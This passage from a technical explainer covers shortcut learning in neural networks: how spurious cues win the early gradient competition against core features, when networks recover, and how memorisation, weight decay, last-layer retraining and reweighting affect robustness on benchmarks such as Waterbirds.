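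Depth makes the contest more one-sided. In a simplified version, a pathway with D layers contributes w^D to a feature, where w is the weight in each layer. The gradient on each weight is then proportional to w^(D−1), so a pathway that is ahead also grows faster. Suppose that one pathway starts with w = 1.1 and the other with w = 1, and that together they must contribute 100:

| Layers per pathway | Final contribution of the leader | Final contribution of the other |
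|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 45 |
| 3 | 72 | 28 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 |
| 7 | 97 | 3 |

Shi and colleagues found the same trend in simulations, including some with nonlinear neurons. With seven-layer pathways, each of the strongest features ended up mostly in one pathway, and the random starting weights determined which one. The image classifier AlexNet, which its designers split across two graphics processors, is a practical example. One half learned mainly colour and the other mainly texture.

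The theory explains why one feature settles in one pathway, but not why two features would settle in different ones, and Shi and colleagues warn against concluding that they would. If colour and shape were each assigned to one of two pathways at random, they would end up in the same one half the time. Ordinary networks also have connections between all their neurons, so they have no predefined pathways.

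*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) describes a similar competition between individual neurons. The neural race reduction, earlier work by Andrew Saxe and others, treated ReLU neurons as gates that switch linear pathways on or off. Pinson holds these gates fixed for short stretches of training. While the loss is still high, the size of a neuron's weights grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the cosine of the angle between its input weights and a target direction. If one neuron points straight at the target and another stays 60° away from it, the first grows a hundredfold in the time the second grows tenfold. The leading neurons then reduce the error, which slows the growth of all the others, so gradient starvation also occurs among neurons that could have learned the same thing.

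Pinson tested the idea on a network of 250 neurons and 200 greyscale photographs. With very small starting weights, a neuron's alignment at step 500 predicted well how large its weights would become. The pattern was weaker with ordinary starting weights and weaker still with 2,000 photographs.

Neurons that respond to different examples compete separately, which could in principle produce one group for colour and another for shape. But each neuron's early target direction is the difference between the two classes' summed inputs, counting only the examples that activate the neuron, and this difference doesn't separate the features. In the two-weight model, if a neuron responded to every example, that direction would be (1.6, 1), a mixture of shortcut and core, so the neurons that win the early competition would carry both. In the XOR model, the same calculation gives the shortcut alone, since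 neither XOR coordinate predicts the label by itself. This fits the finding that the shortcut dominates in every neuron at first.

### What changes if the features share weights?

Gradient starvation works the same way in either case, because an example's error term depends only on the network's output. Qiu and colleagues calculate the effect for two subnetworks that share no weights. Suppose that the shortcut agrees with the label in a share q of the examples, and that the shortcut subnetwork has reached its best possible output. Its error terms are then 1 − q on consistent examples and q on conflicting ones, with an average of 2q(1 − q). Without the shortcut, the average at the start would be 0.5. The gradient that trains the core subnetwork is therefore smaller by a factor of

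4q(1 − q)

At 90% agreement, the core subnetwork gets 36% of its original gradient, and at 99% it gets only 4%. The shortcut's early lead doesn't depend on separate subnetworks, since it follows from the XOR theorem for neurons that carry both features.

Sharing weights changes how much each example trains the core feature. Suppose the two-weight model, after its first step, has a shortcut weight of 0.8 and a core weight of 0.5, and both features pass through one linear neuron with an output weight of 1. The core feature's contribution is then its own weight times the output weight. A conflicting example still raises the core weight, but it lowers the output weight because the neuron's response to that example has the wrong sign. For the same error, a conflicting example increases the core feature's contribution by 0.45 and a consistent example increases it by 2.05. If each feature had its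 own output weight, both increases would be 1.25.

At that point in training, the total gradient on the core feature is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.23 with a shared output weight and 0.22 with separate ones. The cases differ once the network fits the consistent examples and their errors vanish. With these weights, the conflicting examples would then train the core feature only about a third as fast with a shared output weight as with separate ones.

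The game-theoretic model depends more heavily on separation. If one neuron is used for both colour and shape, its updates count towards both training totals, w₁ and w₂, and the payoffs calculated from them no longer have a clear meaning. A network that has divided late in training, in the way Qiu and colleagues observed, would fit the model better. But the shortcut is already ahead by then, so the game would have to start from the weights produced by that earlier competition.

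## Can the core feature catch up later in training?

The core feature can catch up if the network can compute it and keeps making errors on examples that conflict with the shortcut. Once the shortcut fits most of the training set, those errors supply much of the remaining gradient, which pushes the network away from the shortcut and towards the core feature. In experiments with small transformers, many networks switched in this way, some thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) after learning the shortcut, while others never switched. A network can also eliminate the errors by memorising the conflicting examples.

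### How saturation shifts the balance

Suppose a network goes only by colour, and colour conflicts with the label in 10% of its examples. If consistent examples have a margin of γ, conflicting ones have a margin of −γ. The table shows each group's contribution to the average error term under the logistic loss, assuming both features have size 1:

| Margin γ | Consistent examples | Conflicting examples | Net push on the shortcut | Push on the core feature |
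|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.073 | 0.169 | 0.315 |
| 2.2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.098 | −0.082 | 0.114 |

The net push on the shortcut is the difference between the two groups' errors, and the push on the core feature is their sum. At a margin of 2.2, the net push on the shortcut is zero, but the core feature is still being strengthened. Beyond that point, the shortcut shrinks.

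In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the XOR feature recovered because the shortcut weights overshot the balance point and then shrank geometrically, which weakened the suppression of that feature.

Hard examples can dominate the gradient even when there is no shortcut. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on artificial data containing 30 patterns grouped into two classes. Some examples were hard because noise made them resemble the other class. Their share of the loss grew as the network fitted the rest, and by about the sixth epoch they accounted for most of it. In individual neurons, training then moved some ordinary examples opposite to the way their own gradients would have moved them.

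### The parity of a sum and the parity of its largest number

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, tested whether the core feature can catch up, using sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The two agree exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum. The sequence 3, 8, 15, 2, 4 is a conflicting example because its sum, 32, is even but its largest number, 15, is odd.

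They trained transformers with one or two layers, each containing one or two attention heads. An attention head selects which positions in the input to read and passes on information from them. Training lasted 15,000 epochs on 16,384 sequences. Chou and Hoang tested each network every 100 epochs on 2,048 new conflicting sequences, and counted it as generalising if it ever classified all of them correctly. A network that follows the shortcut scores 0% on this test. The table shows how many of the 30 random starts in each setting generalised:

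| Network | Shortcut matches label 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

A more predictive shortcut made generalisation more likely in the two-layer networks but less likely in the one-layer, one-head networks. When the shortcut was 90% predictive, all the networks learned it first, with near-perfect accuracy on consistent sequences and near zero on conflicting ones. None of the one-layer, one-head networks ever got more than 3% of the conflicting sequences right.

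### Measured conflict between the two groups

Chou and Hoang calculated separate gradients from consistent and conflicting test sequences. In all six settings below, the two gradients at some point had an average cosine between −0.98 and −1, usually early in training. By the end, the settings differed widely:

| Network | Shortcut match | Final cosine | Conflicting gradient ÷ consistent gradient |
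|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 50% | −0.458 | 1.0 |
| One layer, one head | 70% | −0.953 | 2.4 |
| One layer, one head | 90% | −0.978 | 8.8 |
| Two layers, two heads | 50% | 0.122 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 70% | −0.498 | 2.6 |
| Two layers, two heads | 90% | −0.077 | 16.8 |

At a 90% match, conflicting sequences therefore produced about 9 to 17 times as much gradient as consistent ones. Chou and Hoang suggest that this stronger gradient reorganises the larger networks.

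However, each gradient is averaged over its own test set, so the ratio compares typical examples, not the total gradient from each group. When training stops making progress, the two groups' total gradients must roughly cancel. With nine consistent examples for every conflicting one, the average conflicting gradient must then be about nine times as large and point the opposite way. The trapped one-layer networks are close to this, with a ratio of 8.8 and a cosine of −0.978. At a 70% match, cancellation would require a ratio of 2.3, and the measured ratio was 2.4. These networks seem to have settled at a balance point like the one in the first table, without finding a change that would help both groups.

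For the two-layer networks, a ratio of 16.8 means the conflicting group's total pull was about 1.9 times that of the consistent group. But the ratio varied greatly between random starts (standard deviation 12.7). Chou and Hoang also measured it at the end of training, when most of these networks had already generalised, so it doesn't measure how strong the conflicting group's pull was when the switch began.

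Among the two-layer, two-head networks at a 90% match, those that generalised had an average final cosine of 0.10, compared with −0.65 for the rest. But networks can still fail to generalise after the conflict ends. With balanced data, the conflict ended in 28 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks, and none of them generalised.

### How attention heads switch rule

One part of an attention head sets how much attention each number receives, and another sets what information the head passes on. In every setting with a match of 70% or more, at least one head came to give larger numbers more attention. The correlation between attention scores and the numbers' ranks peaked between 0.95 and 0.99.

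In the one-layer, one-head networks at a 90% match, this correlation was still 0.97 at the end of training. In the two-layer, two-head networks, it fell from 0.98 to 0.68. Meanwhile, the correlation between what a head passed on and whether each number was odd rose from 0.80 to 0.86, close to the highest possible value of 0.867.

The heads also spread their attention more evenly. On a fixed test sequence, the trapped one-layer networks put 99% of their attention on the largest number. The two-layer, two-head networks put 22% on it when they generalised and 62% when they failed. Computing a sum requires all five numbers, and equal attention would give each at most 20%.

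Chou and Hoang looked for heads that supported the correct answer for both groups by switching off individual heads and copying their activity between consistent and conflicting inputs. At a 90% match, the first such head appeared at epoch 960 on average in two-layer networks with two heads per layer, and at epoch 3,226 in two-layer networks with one head per layer. They suggest that one head learns the shortcut early, which leaves another free to learn the sum. One suitable head is not enough for a network to generalise, since such a head appeared in 27 of the 30 two-layer, one-head networks, of which only 16 generalised.

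Chou and Hoang describe this evidence as correlational. They did not, for example, force a head to stop attending to the largest number and check whether the network then learned the sum.

### Why did balanced data do worst?

Chou and Hoang argue that balanced data give the network no shortcut to saturate, so the gradients from conflicting examples never become relatively large. Results from other tasks fit this. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs as the shortcut matched the label more often. In another version, the label was the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which matches the label a third of the time by chance. Networks of the same size generalised in 93% of runs at a 15% match, 0% at 33% and 90% at 50%. Networks generalised more often when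 the match rate was further from chance, in either direction.

The measurements of attention heads also suggest a different explanation. To use the shortcut, a network must learn which numbers are odd, and it needs the same information to work out the parity of the sum. When attention most closely followed size, the heads' parity correlation was already 0.80 in the two-layer, two-head networks trained at a 90% match, but only 0.29 in those trained on balanced data. The shortcut may therefore help by teaching the network part of the core computation, much as each step of a staircase function helps a network learn the next. One test would be to replace the shortcut with an extra symbol that matches the label equally often but contains no information about the numbers. If the benefit comes from saturation, the symbol should help just as much.

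A network can't learn a digit's shape from its colour, and balanced data help in such cases. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, ordinary training with balanced groups instead of balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 90.0% on Waterbirds, and from 56.6% to 81.5% on coloured digits of which only 0.5% conflicted with the shortcut.

### When minority examples speed up

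The theory in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a formula for how quickly each group's margin changes at the start of training. Let k be the strength of the core feature, s the strength of the shortcut and q the share of consistent examples. The margins initially change at these rates:

majority: ½[k + s(2q − 1)]

minority: ½[k − s(2q − 1)]

Strength here means squared size, so the two-weight model has k = 1 and s = 4. With q = 0.9, the rates are 2.1 and −1.1, which are exactly the margins after its first step. The minority's rate itself changes at about

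⅛[(2q − 1)(s² + ks) − k² − ks(2q − 1)²]

For q = 0.9, this gives three cases:

| Shortcut strength ÷ core strength | Minority margin at the start |
|---|---|
| Below 1.02 | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| 1.02 to 1.25 | Rises faster and faster |
| Above 1.25 | Falls, but more and more slowly |

According to these formulas, whenever the shortcut is strong enough to make the minority worse at first, the decline also starts to slow immediately.

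The formulas describe only the start of training, so they can't show whether a margin that falls more slowly will ever become positive. They also assume fixed tangent features and separate subnetworks for the two features, and they leave out memorisation.

### Memorising the exceptions instead

Memorising most of the conflicting examples greatly weakens the push towards the core feature. In the example with 10% conflicting images, if the network memorises nine out of ten of them, the rest make up only 1% of the training set. The pushes on the shortcut then balance at a margin of 4.5 instead of 2.2, and the push on the core feature at that point is 0.02 instead of 0.18.

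Memorising helps only if the same examples return. Qiu and colleagues mainly trained on fresh data at every step, and their networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. When the dataset was limited, the features that took longer to learn with fresh data also led to worse performance. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations also used fresh data, so they can't show how memorisation would affect recovery.

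Chou and Hoang, by contrast, reused 16,384 of the 3.2 million possible sequences. They measured gradients on test sequences, so their evidence about memorisation is only indirect. The trapped one-layer networks had probably not memorised many conflicting examples, because their test gradients were in the proportion needed for the training gradients to cancel. The balanced two-layer networks may have memorised their conflicting examples. If so, their errors on new sequences would have little to do with the shortcut. That would be consistent with a final cosine near zero and a gradient ratio near 1.

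Whether the network learns something general from a hard example also depends on how visible the shared pattern is. In experiments by Peiffer and colleagues, networks trained with moderate noise generalised well, but heavy noise hid the patterns and led to memorisation. None of these experiments directly measured how the leftover gradient is split between memorising examples and learning the core feature.

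### Weight decay and the delayed switch

A network can memorise its training examples first and generalise only much later, a phenomenon called grokking. Researchers discovered it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites earlier work in which stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reliably made networks generalise sooner. Weight decay keeps changing the weights even when the training examples produce almost no gradient.

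Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, apply this idea to shortcuts. They assume that a shortcut solution and a core solution both fit the training data, and that the shortcut solution has larger weights. If the loss gradient is zero, weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ at each step, where λ is the strength of the decay. The delay before the switch is then proportional to

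(1/ηλ) × log(V_shortcut / V_core)

where V is the sum of the squared weights in each solution. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a tenfold difference in V, the weights take about 5,800 steps to shrink to the size of the core solution. With λ = 0.01, they take about 58,000. Truong and Truong therefore predict that weak decay leaves the shortcut in place, intermediate decay causes a delayed switch and strong decay prevents learning.

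The derivation shows how long the weights take to shrink, but not that the network then uses the core feature. In a ReLU network without bias terms, shrinking all weights by the same factor makes the outputs smaller but doesn't change which class the network predicts. Something else has to make the network switch to the core feature, such as the training loss rising again as the outputs shrink.

The shortcut solution also may not have the larger weights. Truong and Truong assume that it does in their main definition, but they assume the opposite in their argument for why the network finds the shortcut first. In the linear example from Puli and colleagues, combining the shortcut with memorisation required smaller weights than using the core feature, so weight decay would favour the shortcut.

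Truong and Truong tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time in training. They measured accuracy on photographs without borders:

| Weight decay λ | Accuracy of a small convolutional network |
|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | 26–44% |

Weak decay gave the best results, rather than the intermediate range, and the delay was not proportional to 1/λ. Results for a ResNet-18 fit the theory better. Without normalisation layers, it scored 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With batch normalisation, which rescales activity using averages over each batch, it scored 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. At λ = 0.1, replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation lowered the score to 50.5%, although the sum of squared weights fell from its peak by almost the same proportion (67%, compared with 66%). Shrinking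 the weights was therefore not enough to produce the switch.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every weight decay setting. On CelebA, it fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute these results to the lack of a clear difference in weight size between the two solutions. They report that the predicted delay closely fits results on modular arithmetic, but leave the details to a separate paper.

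Strong weight decay can also make a network lose the core feature after learning it. When Chou and Hoang raised weight decay from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks still reached 100% on the conflicting sequences at a 90% match, but 15 of those later fell back to near-shortcut performance. Some networks also regressed at 0.1, so the 77% success rate includes networks that later lost the core feature.

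### Which conditions favour recovery?

A network needs enough capacity to compute the core feature, but how much depends on the task. When Chou and Hoang limited the numbers to between 0 and 10, two-layer, two-head networks generalised in all ten runs at every match rate, including with balanced data. When the task used remainders after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest number, shallower networks did better instead. One-layer, one-head networks generalised in 50% of runs at a 50% match rate, while the best result for any two-layer network was 27%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

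Recovery also requires the shortcut to fail on some training examples. In Truong and Truong's experiments, accuracy on images without borders fell from 78.2% when the border matched the class in 50% of training examples to 74.8% at an 80% match and 58.5% at 95%. At 100%, accuracy was 10.2%, about the level of guessing. Chou and Hoang found the opposite trend between 50% and 90%, but in their setup too, a shortcut that was always right would leave no conflicting examples to trigger a switch.

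The fewer the conflicting examples, the longer recovery takes. LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the delay for a single idealised neuron. If a share c of the examples conflict, the shortcut settles at a margin of γ* = log((1 − c)/c). The core weight then grows exponentially and overtakes the shortcut weight after roughly

log(√γ* / starting core weight) / (2c(1 − c)γ*η)

steps. With a starting core weight of 0.001 and η = 0.05, this is about 370 steps for c = 10%, 1,700 for 1% and 11,400 for 0.1%. The estimate doesn't work for very weak shortcuts, because it ties the neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight. At c = 50% it implies that the neuron would never learn XOR, although the full network learns it easily when there is no shortcut.

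Recovery time can vary widely, even under identical settings. In Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks at a 90% match, accuracy on conflicting sequences began to rise after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs. Many of the networks that later recovered would have looked permanently trapped if training had stopped after 1,000 epochs.

Some weight decay can keep a network changing after it has fitted its training data, but too much can prevent it from learning or keeping the core feature, and the evidence does not show a single best strength. A higher learning rate may also help, as it did in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments.

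Qiu and colleagues found that networks still represented the shortcut after learning the core feature well. The last layer's weights on the shortcut also remained stable, especially when it had been highly predictive in training.

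## How does this competition lead to failure on new data?

A network fails on new data when its output depends heavily on the shortcut and the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Training can produce this dependence in three ways. The network may never have learned the core feature. It may have learned the core feature but give it too little weight in the output. Or it may have memorised the conflicting training examples, after which reducing the training loss no longer requires learning the core feature. The evidence is strongest for the second, because researchers have repaired many failing networks by retraining only the last layer.

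### When the shortcut is absent or reversed

Removing the shortcut is a milder test than reversing it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network's output for a Waterbirds photograph is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird contributes a margin of c and the background a margin of s, the total is c + s when the background matches the bird, c when the background is blank, and c − s when it conflicts. A network with c = 1 and s = 1.5 would classify birds correctly on a blank background but misclassify the same birds on a conflicting one.

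They trained ResNet-50s, already pretrained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird more or less often. They then tested each network on ordinary backgrounds and on plain grey ones:

| Background matches bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
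| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well. They differed in how far a misleading background could override the bird.

A formula from Qiu and colleagues helps explain why a network would keep using the background after learning the bird. If the shortcut matches the label in a share q of the examples and the core feature always does, the average logistic loss is

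q × log(1 + exp(−c − s)) + (1 − q) × log(1 + exp(−c + s))

For a given c, some value of s minimises this loss. At q = 90%, the results are:

| Core margin c | Best shortcut margin s | Margin, shortcut absent | Margin, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.12 | 4 | 2.88 |

The network gets conflicting examples right only if c exceeds ½ log((3q − 1)/(1 − q)), which is 1.42 at 90% agreement and 2.64 at 99%. The best s never reaches zero, however large c becomes. It approaches ½ log(q/(1 − q)), or 1.10 at 90%. (Qiu and colleagues write that it approaches zero, but their loss does not give that limit.)

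The network learns the shortcut faster at first, which shrinks the errors that would have trained the core feature, so c grows more slowly. If training ends before c passes the threshold, the network follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, even though it has learned the core feature.

### Telling the end states apart

Accuracy on new conflicting examples is low in all three cases. Distinguishing the cases requires measuring accuracy on the conflicting examples in the training set and testing whether a new linear classifier can predict the core feature from the frozen hidden layers.

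| End state | Core feature readable from hidden layers | Accuracy on conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature never learned | No | Low, unless memorised |
| Core feature outweighed | Yes | Low, unless memorised |
| Conflicting examples memorised | Yes or no | High |

Memorisation can therefore accompany either of the other two, and real networks often fall in between. On new Waterbirds images, the ResNet-50 that You and colleagues trained correctly classified 36% of landbirds on water and 57% of waterbirds on land, 12 and 13 percentage points below its training accuracy for the same groups. The gaps suggest some memorisation, but the network also got many of its conflicting training examples wrong, so the loss still had a gradient that could change its weights.

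### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images to test whether networks had failed to learn a core feature. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. They trained small ResNets on these images without pretraining. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group.

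They then froze the networks and fitted a new linear classifier to the last hidden layer, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. The new classifier could tell 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, so the networks had learned those features but the shortcut had outweighed them. It could not tell cars from trucks, which is the best example here of a network failing to learn a core feature. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images instead, the classifier could recover all three core features almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

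The same procedure can serve as a remedy, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. They train a network normally, discard its last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset with equally many examples from each group. They use an L1 penalty, which removes many of the features, and average the weights fitted on ten random balanced subsets. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Its shortcut is negation words such as "never", which often accompany contradictions.

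| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although Group DRO uses group labels for the whole training set and trains the whole network. Average accuracy on the training mixture fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, as expected after removing a cue that was useful there. The formula above explains the improvement, since q is 50% in a balanced set and the best s is then zero for any c.

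In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether Group DRO gives a network better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and Group DRO reached 90.6%. Retraining both networks' last layers changed these scores to 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across all their datasets, no method designed for robustness beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer. The best Group DRO networks gained nothing from retraining, so their last layers were already close to optimal.

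A more recent method, from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also leaves the hidden layers unchanged. It rescales and shifts each output of the frozen network, then trains a new classifier on the result. It finds likely minority examples without group labels by checking which examples lie closer to another class's average than to their own class's average. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 20 points on average.

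### How much does last-layer retraining prove?

High scores on Waterbirds are little evidence about whether a network can learn to recognise birds while a shortcut is reducing its errors, because the networks could already recognise birds before they saw the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a new last layer, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. It scored 88.2% on the worst group, compared with 92.9% after full training. A larger network, ConvNeXt, scored 94.0% with only a new last layer and 94.3% after full training. ResNet-50s that started from random weights were not competitive. The results on two-part images are better evidence because those networks had no pretraining.

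The choice of data for the new layer also matters more than the act of retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining had helped even on data with the same imbalance as the training set. They found that retraining on held-back data gave a large improvement over ordinary training when that data was better balanced than the training set, but no improvement when the group proportions were the same. They had first suspected that the benefit came from avoiding neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer comes to represent all training examples of a class almost identically. Held-back examples would escape this and so might give a better classifier, but the networks did not show this collapse within the usual length of training.

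That agrees with the formula, since the same q gives the same best s. But some results seem to conflict with it. Qiu and colleagues improved robustness by retraining the last layer on the original training data with a strong L1 penalty. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, also saw gains from retraining on the original data, but they chose their settings using data from the shifted distribution. The penalty and the tuning may explain these gains.

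Uselis and Oh's main finding is that the last hidden layer is often not the best place to look for the core feature. They fitted linear classifiers to each layer of frozen networks, using only data that contained the shortcut, and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Classifier on last hidden layer | Classifier on best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
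| MultiCelebA (several shortcuts) | 20.8% | 46.0% |

They needed examples from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, but not to train the classifier. On Waterbirds, the earlier layer's advantage nearly disappeared when they trained the classifier on plenty of shifted data, with 94.0% for the second-to-last hidden layer and 93.9% for the last. So the last hidden layer had kept the information about the bird but made it harder to separate from the background. In other networks, the last layer had lost some of the information about the core feature. A ResNet trained on coloured digits, for example, gained 16.8 points when the classifier used an earlier layer, even with plenty of shifted data. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also improved worst-group accuracy by retraining a classifier on features selected from all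 layers.

Some features also mix core and shortcut information. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer re-training to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers therefore pasted patches into images of malignant lesions to test the network on that combination.

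| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues found that the retrained layer still used some neurons that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. They concluded that the method had not removed the shortcut.

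The accuracies raise another doubt. The original network classified 65.0% of malignant lesions correctly with a patch added and 64.4% without one, so the patch did not make it more likely to call them benign. Its errors on malignant lesions may come mainly from the shortage of malignant training images (1,914, compared with 14,445 benign ones). If so, retraining on balanced data would help by making the network more likely to answer "malignant", which is consistent with the 17-point fall in accuracy on benign lesions without a patch. The retrained network is also more accurate on both classes when a patch is present, although a patch should carry no information about the class after balancing. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from photographed ones.

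Reliance on texture is harder to correct by retraining the last layer. When an object's shape and surface texture suggest different classes, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on such images raises it to 81.4%, which suggests that much of the preference for texture lies in the hidden layers.

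### When memorisation removes the incentive

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that a shortcut does the most harm when the network can also memorise the exceptions. They trained a model on data with a core feature, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was five times as strong, and random features that differed from one example to the next. When they made the random features negligible, the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the core feature once the shortcut could do little more to reduce the loss. When the random features were present, the model used them to fit the examples where the shortcut didn't match the label. The loss reached zero, and the model kept following the shortcut on new data.

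They also prove a version of this for linear models with very weak weight decay, as the number of training examples goes to infinity. In both cases the model classifies every training example correctly. Without the random features, it also classifies new examples correctly. With enough random features and a strong enough shortcut, its predictions on new examples almost always follow the shortcut, even if the shortcut matched only slightly more than half of the training labels. Like the analysis by Puli and colleagues, the theorem describes the model at the end of training, not the order in which it learns the features.

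Bayat and colleagues looked for memorisation in a real network by estimating how much its prediction for each Waterbirds image depended on training on that image. The dependence was greater for minority images. After training with their own method, it was lower overall and similar across groups. They take this to mean that less memorisation led to better generalisation, but the measure can't show that the cause ran in that direction. A network that recognises the bird would classify the image correctly without having trained on it, so learning the core feature also lowers the dependence.

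Memorisation is not always harmful. In another experiment, a model learned the true relationship from noisy data and used the random features only to fit the leftover noise. Its predictions for new inputs remained accurate. Memorisation is harmful when the model memorises examples that it could have predicted from the core feature.

Kumar's perturbation study, published in August 2026, connects memorisation more directly to accuracy. Blurring the images changed the trained network's prediction for about 70% of the images in both minority groups, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. As described earlier, retraining with more weight on the flagged images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels.

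Majority images still made up 293 of the 462 flagged images because they are so much more common. The retraining drew equally from flagged and unflagged images of each class. By the published counts, this raised the share of conflicting images from 5% to about 18% among landbirds and 26% among waterbirds. The shortcut was therefore weaker in the new training mixture, but it still held for most images.

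The procedure also made the two classes equally common, which could account for part of the improvement. Waterbirds, the rarer class, gained 23.5 points on land, while landbirds on water gained only 3.2. Ordinary training with balanced classes had reached 81.2% in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, though under different settings. Kumar ran the experiment once, on one dataset, without comparing it to class balancing alone.

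### Giving conflicting examples more weight

If competition between gradients causes the failure, changing the competition should change the outcome. The simplest way to do this is to multiply the gradients of conflicting examples. In the two-weight model, giving both groups equal total weight changes the first step from (0.8, 0.5) to

0.5 × 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2, 1) = (0, 0.5)

The pushes on the shortcut weight cancel, the pushes on the core weight add up, and the shortcut never gets ahead.

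Success with this method shows that the proportions of the two groups matter, but not that they matter because of the order in which the network learns the features. Reweighting also makes the shortcut useless as a predictor, so any learner that favours predictive cues should rely on it less, however its training proceeds.

Reweighting also has a weakness that is predictable from the gradients. Once the network has memorised a conflicting example, its error on that example is close to zero, and multiplying the error by ten leaves it close to zero. Izmailov and colleagues found that on several datasets, worst-group accuracy under reweighting declined as training continued, so they had to stop training early. Retraining the last layer made up for most of the decline. The hidden layers had kept the core feature, and late training had mainly changed how much weight the output layer gave it.

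### Training beside a model that already uses the shortcut

A second intervention removes the training benefit of learning the shortcut without changing the data. One network is trained to rely on the shortcut and then frozen. A second network is trained on the sum of both networks' outputs, but it makes the final predictions alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses this method to separate the shortcut from the core feature. It trains the first network with more weight on the examples that network already fits best, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.

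Suppose the shortcut, colour, matches 90% of the labels and the frozen network has a margin of 2.2, where the two groups' errors balance. The two groups' gradients for colour then cancel out in the second network, but both groups still train it to use shape.

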